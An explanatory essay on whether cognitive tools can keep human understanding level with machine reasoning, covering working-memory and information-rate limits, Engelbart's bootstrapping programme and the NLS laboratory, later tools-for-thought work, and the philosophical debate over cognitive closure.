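# Can cognitive tools keep human understanding level with machine reasoning?

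## What keeping pace would mean, and which human limits are fixed

A cognitive tool is anything outside the brain that changes what a person can think through, such as a notation, a diagram, a computer program, a method or an AI assistant. Nearly all of modern science and mathematics depends on such tools. Machines do a growing share of the reasoning in both fields, and they improve each year. Whether better tools can keep human understanding level with what machines work out is an open question. It matters for science, where people want to know why a result holds, and for AI oversight, meaning people's ability to judge what AI systems do and to correct or stop them.

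Multiplying 347 by 286 shows on a small scale what a cognitive tool does. Most adults can manage each step: 347 times 6 is 2,082, 347 times 80 is 27,760, and 347 times 200 is 69,400. Doing it all mentally is hard because they have to remember the first two products while working out the third, and then add all three to get 99,242. On paper the steps are the same, but the partial products are written down as an external representation, meaning visible information that nobody has to keep in mind. Pencil and paper divide the task into pieces that fit within a person's memory, which stays as small as before.

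### What the mind can hold at once

Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Psychologists measure it by giving people more and more to hold and seeing where they fail. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, showed students lists of two, four, six or eight words, one word a second, each in its own frame on a screen. A second after the last word a question mark appeared in one frame, and in most trials the student had to pick the word that had stood there from a set of candidates. A common formula turns such scores into a capacity:

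K = N × (P − g) / (1 − g)

Here N is the length of the list, P is the share of correct answers and g is the chance of a lucky guess. For example, if someone chooses among all eight words of a list and is right 60% of the time (an invented score), K is 8 × (0.6 − 0.125) / 0.875, or about 4.3 words.

In the 1950s, the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* recounts that Nelson Cowan later brought together data from tests that gave people little help from long-term memory or grouping, and found a limit of four items, give or take one.

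What counts as one item in working memory depends on what a person has learned. With practice, people can combine several items into one unit, called a chunk. A reader of English remembers "cat" as one word, while someone who doesn't know the alphabet has to remember three shapes. Chen and Cowan tested this with pairs of words that people had already learned thoroughly. When the experimenters blocked silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. Chunks can also contain smaller chunks, as when paragraphs are built from phrases, phrases from words, words from letters and letters from strokes, an example given by Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011) in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*. So a limit of three or four chunks sets no obvious limit on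 how much content each chunk stands for, though large chunks take time to learn.

Researchers still argue over what causes the limit. Some propose a fixed number of slots, and others a shared resource that is divided among all the items, so that people remember many things badly instead of a few things well. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes both accounts. The dispute matters little here, because on either account each added item uses some of a limited capacity.

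The errors in Oberauer's experiment are more informative. As the lists grew, students who made mistakes usually chose a word from the list that belonged in another frame, and seldom one that had not been on the list. They ran short of memory for bindings, the links between a word and its place. This is a problem for following an argument, which consists largely of links, such as a step resting on an assumption or one case excluding another.

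Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues directly measured a limit on how many linked variables people can process. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), they asked thirty academic staff and graduate students, all experienced with this type of data, to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. If a drug works only in older patients, the interaction between drug and age is two-way. If that pattern holds for women and reverses for men, the interaction between drug, age and sex is three-way. People can't understand such a pattern one variable at a time, because the effect of each depends on all the others. Participants' accuracy and speed fell markedly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction they did no better than chance. In a university release (2005), Halford said that all these levels of interaction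 are logically possible but "not cognitively manageable".

Halford calls this quantity relational complexity, meaning the number of things a person must relate in a single decision. In *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, Hansell, Halford and colleagues (2015) put the limit at two for most two-year-olds, three for most five-year-olds and four for young adults. They tested 787 people, mostly teenage twins and their siblings, with sentences about who did what to whom, ordering problems and Latin-square puzzles. Genetic influences on relational complexity accounted for 72% of the genetic overlap between reasoning and working memory. This result is consistent with the idea that four chunks and four variables are measures of the same limit, but it does not prove it.

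### How fast people take things in and act

Serial bandwidth is the rate at which a person can take in or act on task-relevant information, one item at a time. It is measured in bits per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The neuroscientist Markus Meister gave The Transmitter the example of a typist who could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Since 1,000 is close to 2^10, the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

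*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects such measurements from the better part of a century. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Slow fingers do not explain this result, because rates are also low when people only have to take information in. One champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspected it for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards needed 12.74 seconds for a deck, or nearly 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising binary digits is about 5 bits per second. These are the best-trained people in the world at taking in information quickly, so their results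 are some evidence that practice does not raise the rate very far.

Language seems to carry information faster than 10 bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, and that languages spoken faster carry less information per syllable. Much of the gap between 39 and 10 comes from how one counts information. A word carries less information when the listener can partly predict it. *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word in recorded English conversations was, given roughly the previous half-minute of talk, and found a rate of about 13 bits per second.

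Reading has the same ambiguity. Xie and Alanwar give 238 words a minute as the ordinary speed for non-fiction. Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, but at their own allowance of one bit per character, 238 words a minute is only about 20 bits per second. The speed in words is more certain and more useful. At that pace, a 100,000-word book takes about seven hours to read.

Other experiments cast doubt on a single universal rate. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) varied how uncertain a display was and how long people saw it. It estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the process that selects what reaches the conscious mind, at only 3 to 4 bits per second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that when people tracked a moving target,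 the rate rose with the difficulty of the task. A range from a few bits to a few tens of bits per second is a safer summary than 10.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raise a more basic objection in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. As Xie and Alanwar report it, the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which the two neuroscientists say engages most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Standing, walking and recovering from a trip all need fast streams of signals that a count of keystrokes leaves out. If those signals are included, Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024), "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". He agreed with Zheng and Meister about conscious tasks, calling their argument "pretty airtight". The objection therefore weakens the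 case for 10 bits per second as a figure for the whole brain, but does much less to weaken it as a limit on following a proof or judging a plan, which people do deliberately.

Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant would not get around the limit, since their evidence suggests that thinking is slower than speech or movement. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious because all the estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible, though nobody has measured one. Jiang still expects strongly diminishing returns, because a person has to form, select and confirm each thought before it counts as theirs.

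Jiang also points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share a language and a history, because a few words call up knowledge that both already have. Bits per second count a person's choices but don't measure their value. One keystroke can add a letter to a note or start a program that runs for a week. Any case for cognitive tools has to rest on making each choice more valuable, since the number of choices per second hardly changes.

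### Gains that level off and gains that compound

The dispute over tools is easiest to state using the ratio of what a person can do with tools to what the same person can do without them. A constant-factor gain keeps this ratio below some fixed bound, however hard the problems or strong the machines become. A compounding gain helps produce the next gain, so the ratio keeps growing.

The numbers in the table are invented. The ability of a person without tools stays at 1, while the machine's ability starts at 1 and doubles each year. All three sets of tools start by doubling what a person can do. The constant-factor tools then approach a ceiling of 10, halving the remaining gap every two years.

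| Year | Machine | Person with constant-factor tools | Person with compounding tools, doubling every two years | Person with compounding tools, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 9 | 16 | 128 |
| 8 | 256 | 9.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.75 | 64 | 2,048 |

In year 2 the constant-factor tools look better than the slower compounding ones, and in year 4 the two are level. People therefore can't tell from a few good years which kind of tool they have. Compounding alone is also not enough. The tools that double every two years have no ceiling, but by year 10 their user is at a sixteenth of the machine's level. People keep pace only if the ratio grows about as fast as the machine does.

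Human ability isn't a single number, and how much tools increase it depends heavily on the task. Paper barely helps a person add two small numbers, but a person without tools has almost no ability to add up a national census, so the ratio of aided to unaided ability for that task is enormous. A claim that tools have multiplied human ability by ten, or by a million, means little without a specified task and unit.

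### Speed, span and reach

Human limits can mean limits on speed, span, or reach. Speed is how fast people take things in. Span is the size of the problem they can grasp at one time. Reach is what they could come to grasp given unlimited time and notes to return to.

Tools affect some of these limits more than others. Paper greatly extends reach but doesn't increase speed. A well-learned concept widens the effective span by combining several items into one chunk. A summary saves the reader time by leaving out most of the subject.

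The claim that people can understand anything is usually about reach, while the claim that they cannot keep up is about speed, so both can be true. A person who reads 238 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through about 28.6 million words. Suppose that machines write 10 million words of reasoning worth reading in one year, and double that amount each year after. The reader falls behind in the third year, even if they can understand every page. Halford's graphs raise a different problem, which is span. More time helps with a five-way interaction only if the reader finds a way to regroup the variables, and a helpful regrouping may not always exist, however long the reader has.

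### Understanding a result and knowing that it is right

Here, comprehension means understanding why a result holds well enough to explain it, predict similar cases and use it elsewhere. Verification means establishing that the result is correct, with or without comprehension.

The multiplication from the beginning shows the difference between checking an answer and understanding it. A clerk who has learned the procedure by rote can check every line and confirm that 347 times 286 is 99,242, and a calculator can confirm it faster. Neither check requires anyone to know why the method works. Someone who understands the method can explain that 286 is 200 plus 80 plus 6, and that multiplying 347 by each part and adding the results gives the same total. That person can also say at once that 347 times 285 must be 347 less, or 98,895, and can use the same idea in algebra. But understanding does not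 guarantee a correct answer, since the same person may still make a mistake in the addition.

Verification and comprehension can also make very different demands on a person. Verification often breaks into small steps that a clerk or a program can take one at a time, while comprehension requires someone to hold the main links in mind together, and working memory limits how many a person can hold.

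Some people expect tools for thought to compound, with each good tool helping to build the next, so that human understanding can keep growing alongside the machines. Others reply that attention, working memory and reading speed are fixed, so each tool brings only a constant-factor gain and improving machines will eventually surpass the limit of human understanding. A third view is that people don't need to keep up in comprehension if they can reliably verify what the machines produce.

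## The case that tools for thought compound

The best-known case that tools for thought can keep building on one another comes from *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a 1962 report for the US Air Force by Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a condensed version, opens by defining success as people comprehending things faster and better, and gaining a useful grasp of situations that used to be too complex for them. Their solutions should improve in the same ways. Engelbart was therefore making a claim about people's understanding as well as about how much work they get done.

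### A person with tools as one system

Engelbart began by observing that nobody works with native ability alone. Someone writing a letter uses a pen or a keyboard, a language, a method for getting from a rough idea to a finished page, and years of practice. He sorted such aids into artefacts, language, methodology and training. He used "language" to include the concepts into which a person divides the world as well as the symbols for them. He wanted to improve the whole system, which he called H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he or she is trained.

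Engelbart held that the mind moves only in small steps. Solving a complex problem takes a much larger step than anyone can manage, so aids break it into small ones, as paper does when someone multiplies 347 by 286. He did not plan to raise native intelligence. He proposed an inventory of "basic capabilities" that no redesign could usefully change, such as how far a finger extends, and wanted to build on those. He accepted these limits but denied that they determine what people and their aids can do together.

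Engelbart then argues that complex abilities are built from simpler ones. Muscle movements make a pencil stroke, strokes make letters, letters make a memo, and writing memos is part of running a committee. An improvement at a low level can therefore reorganise everything above it. His example was an imaginary typewriter that retypes a line from an old draft when the writer sweeps a reading stylus over it. At first this only saves some typing, but once copying takes almost no effort, a writer can put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, keep special files that feed into current work, and follow trails of thought that would have become too tangled on paper. Changes also travel downward, because a new ability near the top may give people a use for a lower-level skill that had none before.

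The boldest part of Engelbart's argument concerns symbols. Counting lets a shepherd remember the number 27 instead of what each of 27 sheep looks like. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. Engelbart added that the physical means of handling symbols, such as a stick and sand or a pencil and paper, affect both a culture's language and its capacity for effective thought. In his account, people first handled concepts without symbols, then symbols in their heads, then symbols on paper. A computer that rearranged symbols on command would open a fourth stage, with concepts that nobody at the third could foresee, just as people without writing could not have foreseen long division.

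Everyday experience, such as moving from a typewriter to a word processor, supports the claim about the hierarchy. Engelbart adopted the claim about symbols as a hypothesis for the sake of discussion, and his only direct evidence for it was one small experiment.

### The pencil and the brick

Engelbart could not yet build a better writing tool, so his team tested a worse one by tying a pencil to a brick and timing how long it took to write "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

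| Method | Seconds | Words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 | 60 |
| Ordinary pencil | 20 | 21 |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large letters | 42 | 10 |
| Pencil tied to a brick, normal letters | 65 | 6.5 |

The brick made writing at normal letter size more than three times slower, and writing the sentence twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart asked what civilisation would have become if people had never had a better pencil. He thought commerce and government would have kept records in a quite different form, fewer people would have tried out difficult new concepts in writing, and symbols would have evolved to need less movement. *Writing Bricks* (Roach, 2024) quotes a later talk in which Engelbart called it "only a matter of happenstance" that people can write as fast as they do.

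In *Computer Lib/Dream Machines* (1974), Ted Nelson admired the example and explained its odd design by saying that Engelbart demonstrated a loss of intellect because he could not yet demonstrate a gain.

The table gives writing times, and nobody measured whether the writers' thinking suffered. A loss from a worse tool also doesn't guarantee a matching gain from a better one. A short-sighted person can't read a road sign without glasses, but a second pair on top of the first doesn't help. The brick example makes it plausible that thought depends on tools, but leaves open whether better tools would keep improving it.

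### Improving the way people improve

Engelbart expected gains to continue because of bootstrapping, the strategy of using new tools first to help make better ones. In 1962 he recommended that four to six researchers build tools for their own programming. Programming was a large part of their research, so each new tool would help them make the next. He thought this work "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely".

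*Toward High-Performance Organizations* (Engelbart, 1992) divides the strategy into three activities. A is an organisation's main work, such as designing aircraft. B improves A, for instance by giving the designers better drawing software. C improves B, perhaps by finding out faster which software the designers need. Money spent on A brings a single boost, while money spent on B makes A improve faster, and money spent on C makes that rate of improvement rise faster. Engelbart called the effects of B and C "single and double compounding".

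Taken literally, neither is compounding in the way that interest compounds. A steady B activity adds the same amount of ability each year, which gives a straight line. A steady C activity makes each year's addition larger than the last by a fixed amount, so ability grows roughly as the square of time. Exponential growth needs something more: the ability that people have already gained must speed up further gains in proportion. One equation covers all these cases:

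dH/dt = r × H^p

H is what people can do with their tools, dH/dt is how fast it grows, r is a positive constant, and p is the strength of the feedback. When p is 0, better tools do nothing to speed up the making of tools. When p is ½, doubling people's ability makes improvement about 1.4 times as fast, and H again grows as the square of time. When p is 1, doubling ability doubles the speed of improvement, and the solution is exponential:

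H = H₀ × e^(rt)

H₀ is the ability at the start. The figures below are invented, with H₀ at 1 and r at 0.2 a year.

| Years | No feedback (p = 0) | Weak feedback (p = ½) | Full feedback (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 7 | 16 | 403 |
| 60 | 13 | 49 | about 163,000 |

Engelbart did include feedback. In his diagrams, the products of B and C flow back into B and C, which is what he meant by bootstrapping. But a diagram can't establish the value of p. If p is above zero, gains compound in the sense that each helps produce the next. To stay level with machines that double at regular intervals, people would need a p of at least 1, and if p were exactly 1, they would also need an r as large as the machines'.

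Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, accepted that returns on B eventually fall and proposed C to raise them. But returns on C could also fall, and adding a D activity to improve C would only postpone the problem.

### What the laboratory built, and why it did not spread

Engelbart got the chance to try bootstrapping. From 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded work that grew into his Augmentation Research Center at SRI. The team built the oN-Line System (NLS), in which people wrote, linked and edited documents on a screen, ran programs and planned their work. They pointed with a mouse, which the laboratory had invented, and could give commands with the other hand on a five-key pad.

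On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a conference in San Francisco. Charles Irby was "completely blown away", as he recalled when introducing Engelbart's memoir *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, and soon joined the team. A trade magazine, Electronic Design (1969), reported that the researchers were using their own tools to develop the system further, which it called "intellectual bootstrapping", so the feedback loop did run, at least within that one lab.

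The most ambitious tool for group thinking was the Journal, a permanent, indexed record whose entries could link to one another. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, count more than 30,000 entries in five years. They judge that it worked well for sharing immature ideas quickly, but are less certain that it ever helped with the planning its designers had intended it to support.

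In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run the information centre of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, expecting the people who consulted it to become the next users of NLS, but most of them wanted a library. In 1973 Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, admitted in a memo that the centre often had to see its users' needs "in NLS terms" and so sometimes missed what they needed. The laboratory was also trying to run a dependable service on a system that its researchers kept changing. People on the network chose simpler programs for electronic mail.

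Meanwhile, Bill English, Jeff Rulifson and others who had built NLS left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 and 1971. Cybercultural's *1969* reports that the team eventually lost half its members. Researchers at PARC redesigned the interface to be easy to use, keeping the mouse and dropping the five-key pad. Those who stayed with Engelbart spent part of 1972 in compulsory discussion groups, where they complained that their goals were unclear and that they had too little say.

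Accounts differ on when the laboratory lost its funding. Bardini and Friedewald say ARPA stopped funding it in 1974. In his memoir, Engelbart dates the end of ARPA and Air Force support to 1977, but adds that from 1974 the money went increasingly to other people's goals and that his own line of research "virtually stopped". In 1977 SRI sold the system to Tymshare, which renamed it Augment and marketed it for office work.

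Some of this was bad luck, but part of it follows from the strategy, because people who build tools for themselves get tools that suit them. After years of practice, the laboratory's programmers could work quickly with both hands, while a newcomer needed long training and had easier programs to choose from. Even if ability compounded within the group, it would not have spread to people who declined the training. Engelbart blamed the demand for ease of use. He argued that a tricycle is easier to ride than a bicycle, but learning to balance on two wheels brings enormous benefits, and he asked why nobody expected people to make a similar effort with computers.

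### Partners, notations and new media

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was the first ARPA official to fund Engelbart. *Extending Interactivity* (2019) credits him with bringing interactive computing from the Boston area to California. In his essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), Licklider pictured people and computers thinking together. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

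Licklider expected this partnership to last only until machines could do the thinking without people, whereas Engelbart's upward spiral had no end date. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions people considered their own. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military importance before 1980. Licklider took this to leave about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. He still expected those years to be the most creative in history.

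Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, gave a more detailed account of how a tool might change thought in his 1979 lecture "Notation as a Tool of Thought". In APL, the expression ⍳5 produces the numbers from 1 to 5, and +/⍳5 adds them up to give 15. Anyone who has seen this can guess that ×/⍳5 multiplies them, which gives 120. Iverson valued notation that is suggestive in this way, so that an expression from one problem points towards a useful expression for another. This is a small example of one gain helping to produce the next.

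Alan Kay, a leading researcher at PARC, wanted users to make their own tools. In "Personal Dynamic Media" (1977), he and Adele Goldberg described children who wrote programs on an early personal computer. One girl, who had never programmed, decided she should be able to draw on the screen. She built a sketching tool and kept adding features, including a menu of brushes. If children can do the work that Engelbart assigned to B, the feedback loop can extend beyond the laboratory.

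The interface designer Bret Victor focused on what people can see. In "Up and Down the Ladder of Abstraction" (2011), he takes a simple program that steers a toy car along a bending road. Watching the car shows the reader one moment at a time. Drawing its path shows the entire run at once, and overlaying the paths for many steering settings shows which settings send the car off the road. The reader can then compare dozens of runs by eye instead of from memory, and so can consider more at once without a larger working memory.

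In "Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" (2017), Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen distinguish cognitive outsourcing, where a person hands a problem to a machine and receives an answer, from cognitive transformation, where the person gains new operations to think with from the machine. One of their examples is a typeface design tool built on a neural network trained on many existing fonts. The user moves a control to make a font bolder or narrower and watches every letter change together. A designer who plays with the tool for long enough may come to think about fonts in terms of those controls. If the same network just delivered a finished font, the designer would learn nothing.

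Nielsen returned to the subject with Andy Matuschak in "How Can We Develop Transformative Tools for Thought?" (2019). They had written an online introduction to quantum computing with short questions built into the text. Readers answer the questions again over the following weeks and months, at growing intervals, until they remember the answers. A reader who remembers the basic ideas can treat each as a single chunk, which leaves more working memory free for harder material. Matuschak and Nielsen also thought that computers had not yet changed human thought nearly as much as writing or language had.

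### Which gains compounded

Computer hardware is the clearest case of compounding since 1962. Engineers use computers to design chips, and the new chips go into the computers they use to design the next ones. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and some processors now have more than 100 billion. That is about 25 doublings in a little over 50 years. Huge spending on factories also drove this growth, so the feedback from tools explains only part of it. Software has a similar loop, since programmers write each new compiler and editor using older ones, which made programming a good place for Engelbart to begin.

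Those gains improved the machines first. The three improvements Engelbart wanted in 1963 are the easiest standard for judging whether people's comprehension also benefited.

Tools have had a mixed effect on speed. In 1962, Engelbart imagined a pocket device that could show a one-paragraph definition of any word within three seconds, and wondered how it would affect vocabulary and education. A phone now does this and far more. People find a text much faster than they used to, but they still read it at the same pace.

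Comprehension has probably improved in some areas. A student who drags a slider and watches a wave change shape can see a relation they might have missed in a page of equations. People can also study systems that were once out of reach, such as the global climate, because computers can run models that nobody could work through by hand. But nobody has shown the feedback that exponential growth requires, in which people who understand more go on to make better tools for understanding, faster each time.

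By 1997, many of Engelbart's ideas were common in personal computers and on the web, according to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*. But in 2003 he said the really substantial payoff had still not come. He pointed to a network of disaster-response organisations whose members all had computers and the internet but still found it very hard to share information across their systems.

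A programmer's undated notes, Dercuano's *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, make a similar point from daily work. With free software, one person can prepare documents that Engelbart's whole team could not have managed in 1962. But quoting one document in another often still means retyping the passage, a chore that Engelbart's imaginary typewriter removed, because the programmer's document viewer sometimes ignores the mouse and has no easy way to display an excerpt. This is only one person's experience, but it fits Engelbart's theory rather well: where a low-level process stays clumsy, more computing power does little to reorganise the work that depends on it.

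Engelbart's framework is also ambiguous about who is supposed to gain. He wrote that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person and tools. By that measure, a system whose machine doubles in power each year keeps improving even if the person understands no more than before. But he also wrote that the system's work on a problem serves to develop the person's "mental structure" to the point where the person can make the key decision, which makes the person's comprehension the only measure of gain.

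As long as machines did clerical work, both measures could rise together. They diverge once a machine takes the key step itself. An early sign of this appears in an imagined demonstration in Engelbart's 1962 report, where a user explains that the computer, nicknamed the Clerk, now checks arguments for inconsistencies and redundancy, so people need to think less and less about the details of building them. In 2003 Engelbart insisted on distinguishing augmentation, which extends what people can do, from automation, which does a task for them. Carter and Nielsen distinguish transformation from outsourcing in nearly the same way. A machine that reasons better each year but returns only answers automates reasoning without increasing human understanding, which was Engelbart's goal.

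### The reply that hardly anyone has tried

Defenders of the programme reply that it ended before anyone could judge it. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ* says that innovation at the laboratory stopped only when it lost all its funding, as rival ideas such as office automation, artificial intelligence and the personal computer became popular. It describes the strategy as still viable and ready for any organisation to copy.

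The staffing figures give this some support. Engelbart's memoir puts the staff at about 18 in 1969 and 45 in 1976, though Bardini and Friedewald give some 30 for the earlier date. The research lasted little more than a decade. Engelbart's framework combined artefacts with new language, methods and training, and he thought all four had to evolve together. The companies that later made the mouse and the window universal took over the artefacts and mostly left out the other three parts, so only the artefacts were widely tested.

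Defenders can also explain why so few people have tried to build such tools. Matuschak and Nielsen argue that a new tool for thought is expensive to invent and cheap to copy, so companies have little reason to fund one. Engelbart similarly argued that markets reward a better tricycle but can't value a bicycle that nobody has yet learned to ride. He wanted governments and groups of competing firms to jointly fund C activities, the work of getting better at improving, as the Pentagon had funded the early internet.

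This is a good reason not to treat the fate of NLS as a refutation, but it isn't evidence that the spiral works. The Doug Engelbart Institute points to the laboratory's inventions, which were impressive, but an invention is a product of B. Nobody recorded whether the staff came to understand hard problems better, or whether gains came sooner each year. At the start, Engelbart had advised against controlled experiments because he expected real gains to be obvious, and he wanted more science only if none had appeared after a year or so. The Institute's own staff gave the system its longest trial, using Augment until 2011, according to the Institute's *About NLS / Augment*, but using a finished tool for decades doesn't test whether tools improve one another.

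Ten years might have been too short in any case. In the invented figures above, ability after a decade is 3 with no feedback, 4 with weak feedback and 7.4 with full feedback. Without a way to measure comprehension, nobody in the laboratory could have told which of these applied to them. A proper trial would follow several generations of tools, give the users of each generation unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty, and record how long they took before they could explain the answer in their own words.

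## The case that nothing is beyond human understanding in principle

Engelbart's upward spiral could stop even if toolmakers never ran out of ideas, because people might reach a subject that the human mind cannot grasp with any tool. Several philosophers and scientists, whom the philosopher Owen Flanagan named the "new mysterians", believe that such subjects exist. Their opponents answer that people could eventually understand anything that can be understood.

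### Why some thoughts might be out of reach

The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the pessimists' main term, cognitive closure. In his *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind whose every idea must copy something it has perceived. That mind could never think of atoms, so it could never explain why ice melts. It might still notice that melting needs an explanation, so being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer.

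McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain produces it, but argues that people can't find that property by looking inward or by studying the brain. One of his arguments is that a full theory of how brains produce experience would cover bats, which find their way by echoes, so anyone who understood the theory would know what using echoes feels like to a bat. McGinn thinks no human can know that. He later suggested that people can't explain consciousness because they understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws that govern how the parts combine, a method he believes doesn't work for consciousness.

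The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. Chomsky (2020) argues that the same properties of mind that let people think about so much should also limit what they can ask and answer. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection is unlikely to have produced a brain that can grasp everything, because brains use a lot of energy and our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children.

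Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued without relying on biology that any finite mind has some built-in structure, which restricts the thoughts it can have. He concluded that there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) quote this phrase in *The end of science?* and then argue against the idea. If Fodor is right, thinking machines have blind spots too, though not necessarily the same ones as humans.

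Pinker and Fodor make it plausible that limits exist somewhere, but they don't show where. Vlerick (2017) also argues, in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, that constraints don't imply limits. Biology shapes how people represent the world, but that doesn't mean there is anything they can't represent. Someone who writes only in English is similarly constrained in how they put things, but may still be able to write about any subject. McGinn has more to prove because he names a specific subject that he thinks is beyond human understanding and gives a reason.

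### Having a theory and being able to picture it

Boudry and his co-authors reply that the pessimists conflate several questions. They distinguish the ability to develop an accurate scientific account of something (representational access) from an immediate, intuitive grasp of that account (imaginative understanding).

One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. The number of corners doubles with each dimension, so a square has 4, a cube 8 and a tesseract 16. Four edges meet at each corner of a tesseract and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. The same reasoning gives 8 × 3 / 2 = 12 edges for a cube, which anyone can check by counting. Mathematicians can work out this and much more about tesseracts, though they probably can't picture one the way they can picture a cube.

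Quantum mechanics is a harder case. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Boudry and colleagues ask whether McGinn would call people closed to the quantum world. If so, closure is compatible with an excellent science of the subject, and consciousness might one day have one too. If not, confusion about consciousness is weak evidence of closure, because physicists are also confused by a theory they use every day. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry had already accused McGinn of conflating two meanings of "understanding": having a good science of something and not being confused by it.

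Imaginative understanding can also improve. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the calculations, while an expert often senses that a conclusion is wrong before finding the mistake. Experts get there partly through analogies with things they already know. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, for example, limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. It sounds bizarre, but a similar rule holds for every wave, including sound:

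Δx × Δk ≥ ½

Δx is how far the wave spreads in space, and Δk is the spread of its wavenumbers, which are higher for shorter wavelengths. A very short burst of sound has to mix many wavelengths, so a small Δx requires a large Δk. In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum p equals ℏk, where k is its wavenumber and ℏ is a constant. Multiplying both sides of Δx × Δk ≥ 1/2 by ℏ then gives Heisenberg's principle, Δx × Δp ≥ ℏ/2, so a student who knows waves well already understands most of the derivation.

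Analogies can also build on one another, which is compounding on a small scale. The idea that the planets go round the sun once seemed absurd. Newton made orbits easier to grasp by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, and Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system, with electrons going round the nucleus like planets. But analogies can also mislead, and physicists have since replaced Rutherford's picture.

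People can understand something without picturing it, but knowing a correct formula isn't enough. Someone who can explain why a tesseract has 32 edges, and can work out that its five-dimensional counterpart has 32 × 5 / 2 = 80, understands the result without seeing the shape, while someone who has only memorised the formula doesn't. Pessimists therefore can't rely on our inability to picture something, and optimists can't assume that people understand every accurate theory they have. McGinn makes the second point in *Mysterianism Revisited*, where he distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding what it is about.

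### Brains with tools, and limits without walls

Pessimists usually discuss a single brain working without tools. Boudry and colleagues compare this to asking whether people can detect ultraviolet light. People can't detect it with the naked eye, but they have built instruments that do. Climate models extend thought in the same way.

In one thought experiment, alien scientists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They notice that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, and conclude that people will never grasp curved space-time or quantum waves unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but physicists now work with both.

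People can also extend their minds by working with others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "distributed comprehension" for understanding that a group has as a whole but no single member has in full. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, which took an enormous accelerator and thousands of collaborators. Boudry and colleagues say the scientific community understands the discovery collectively, and they see no definite limit to what such a community could understand.

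Some who hold this view expect that if human understanding has a limit, it is a soft one. Each advance would take more effort than the last, but no particular advance would be impossible. A hard limit would stop inquiry at a definite point.

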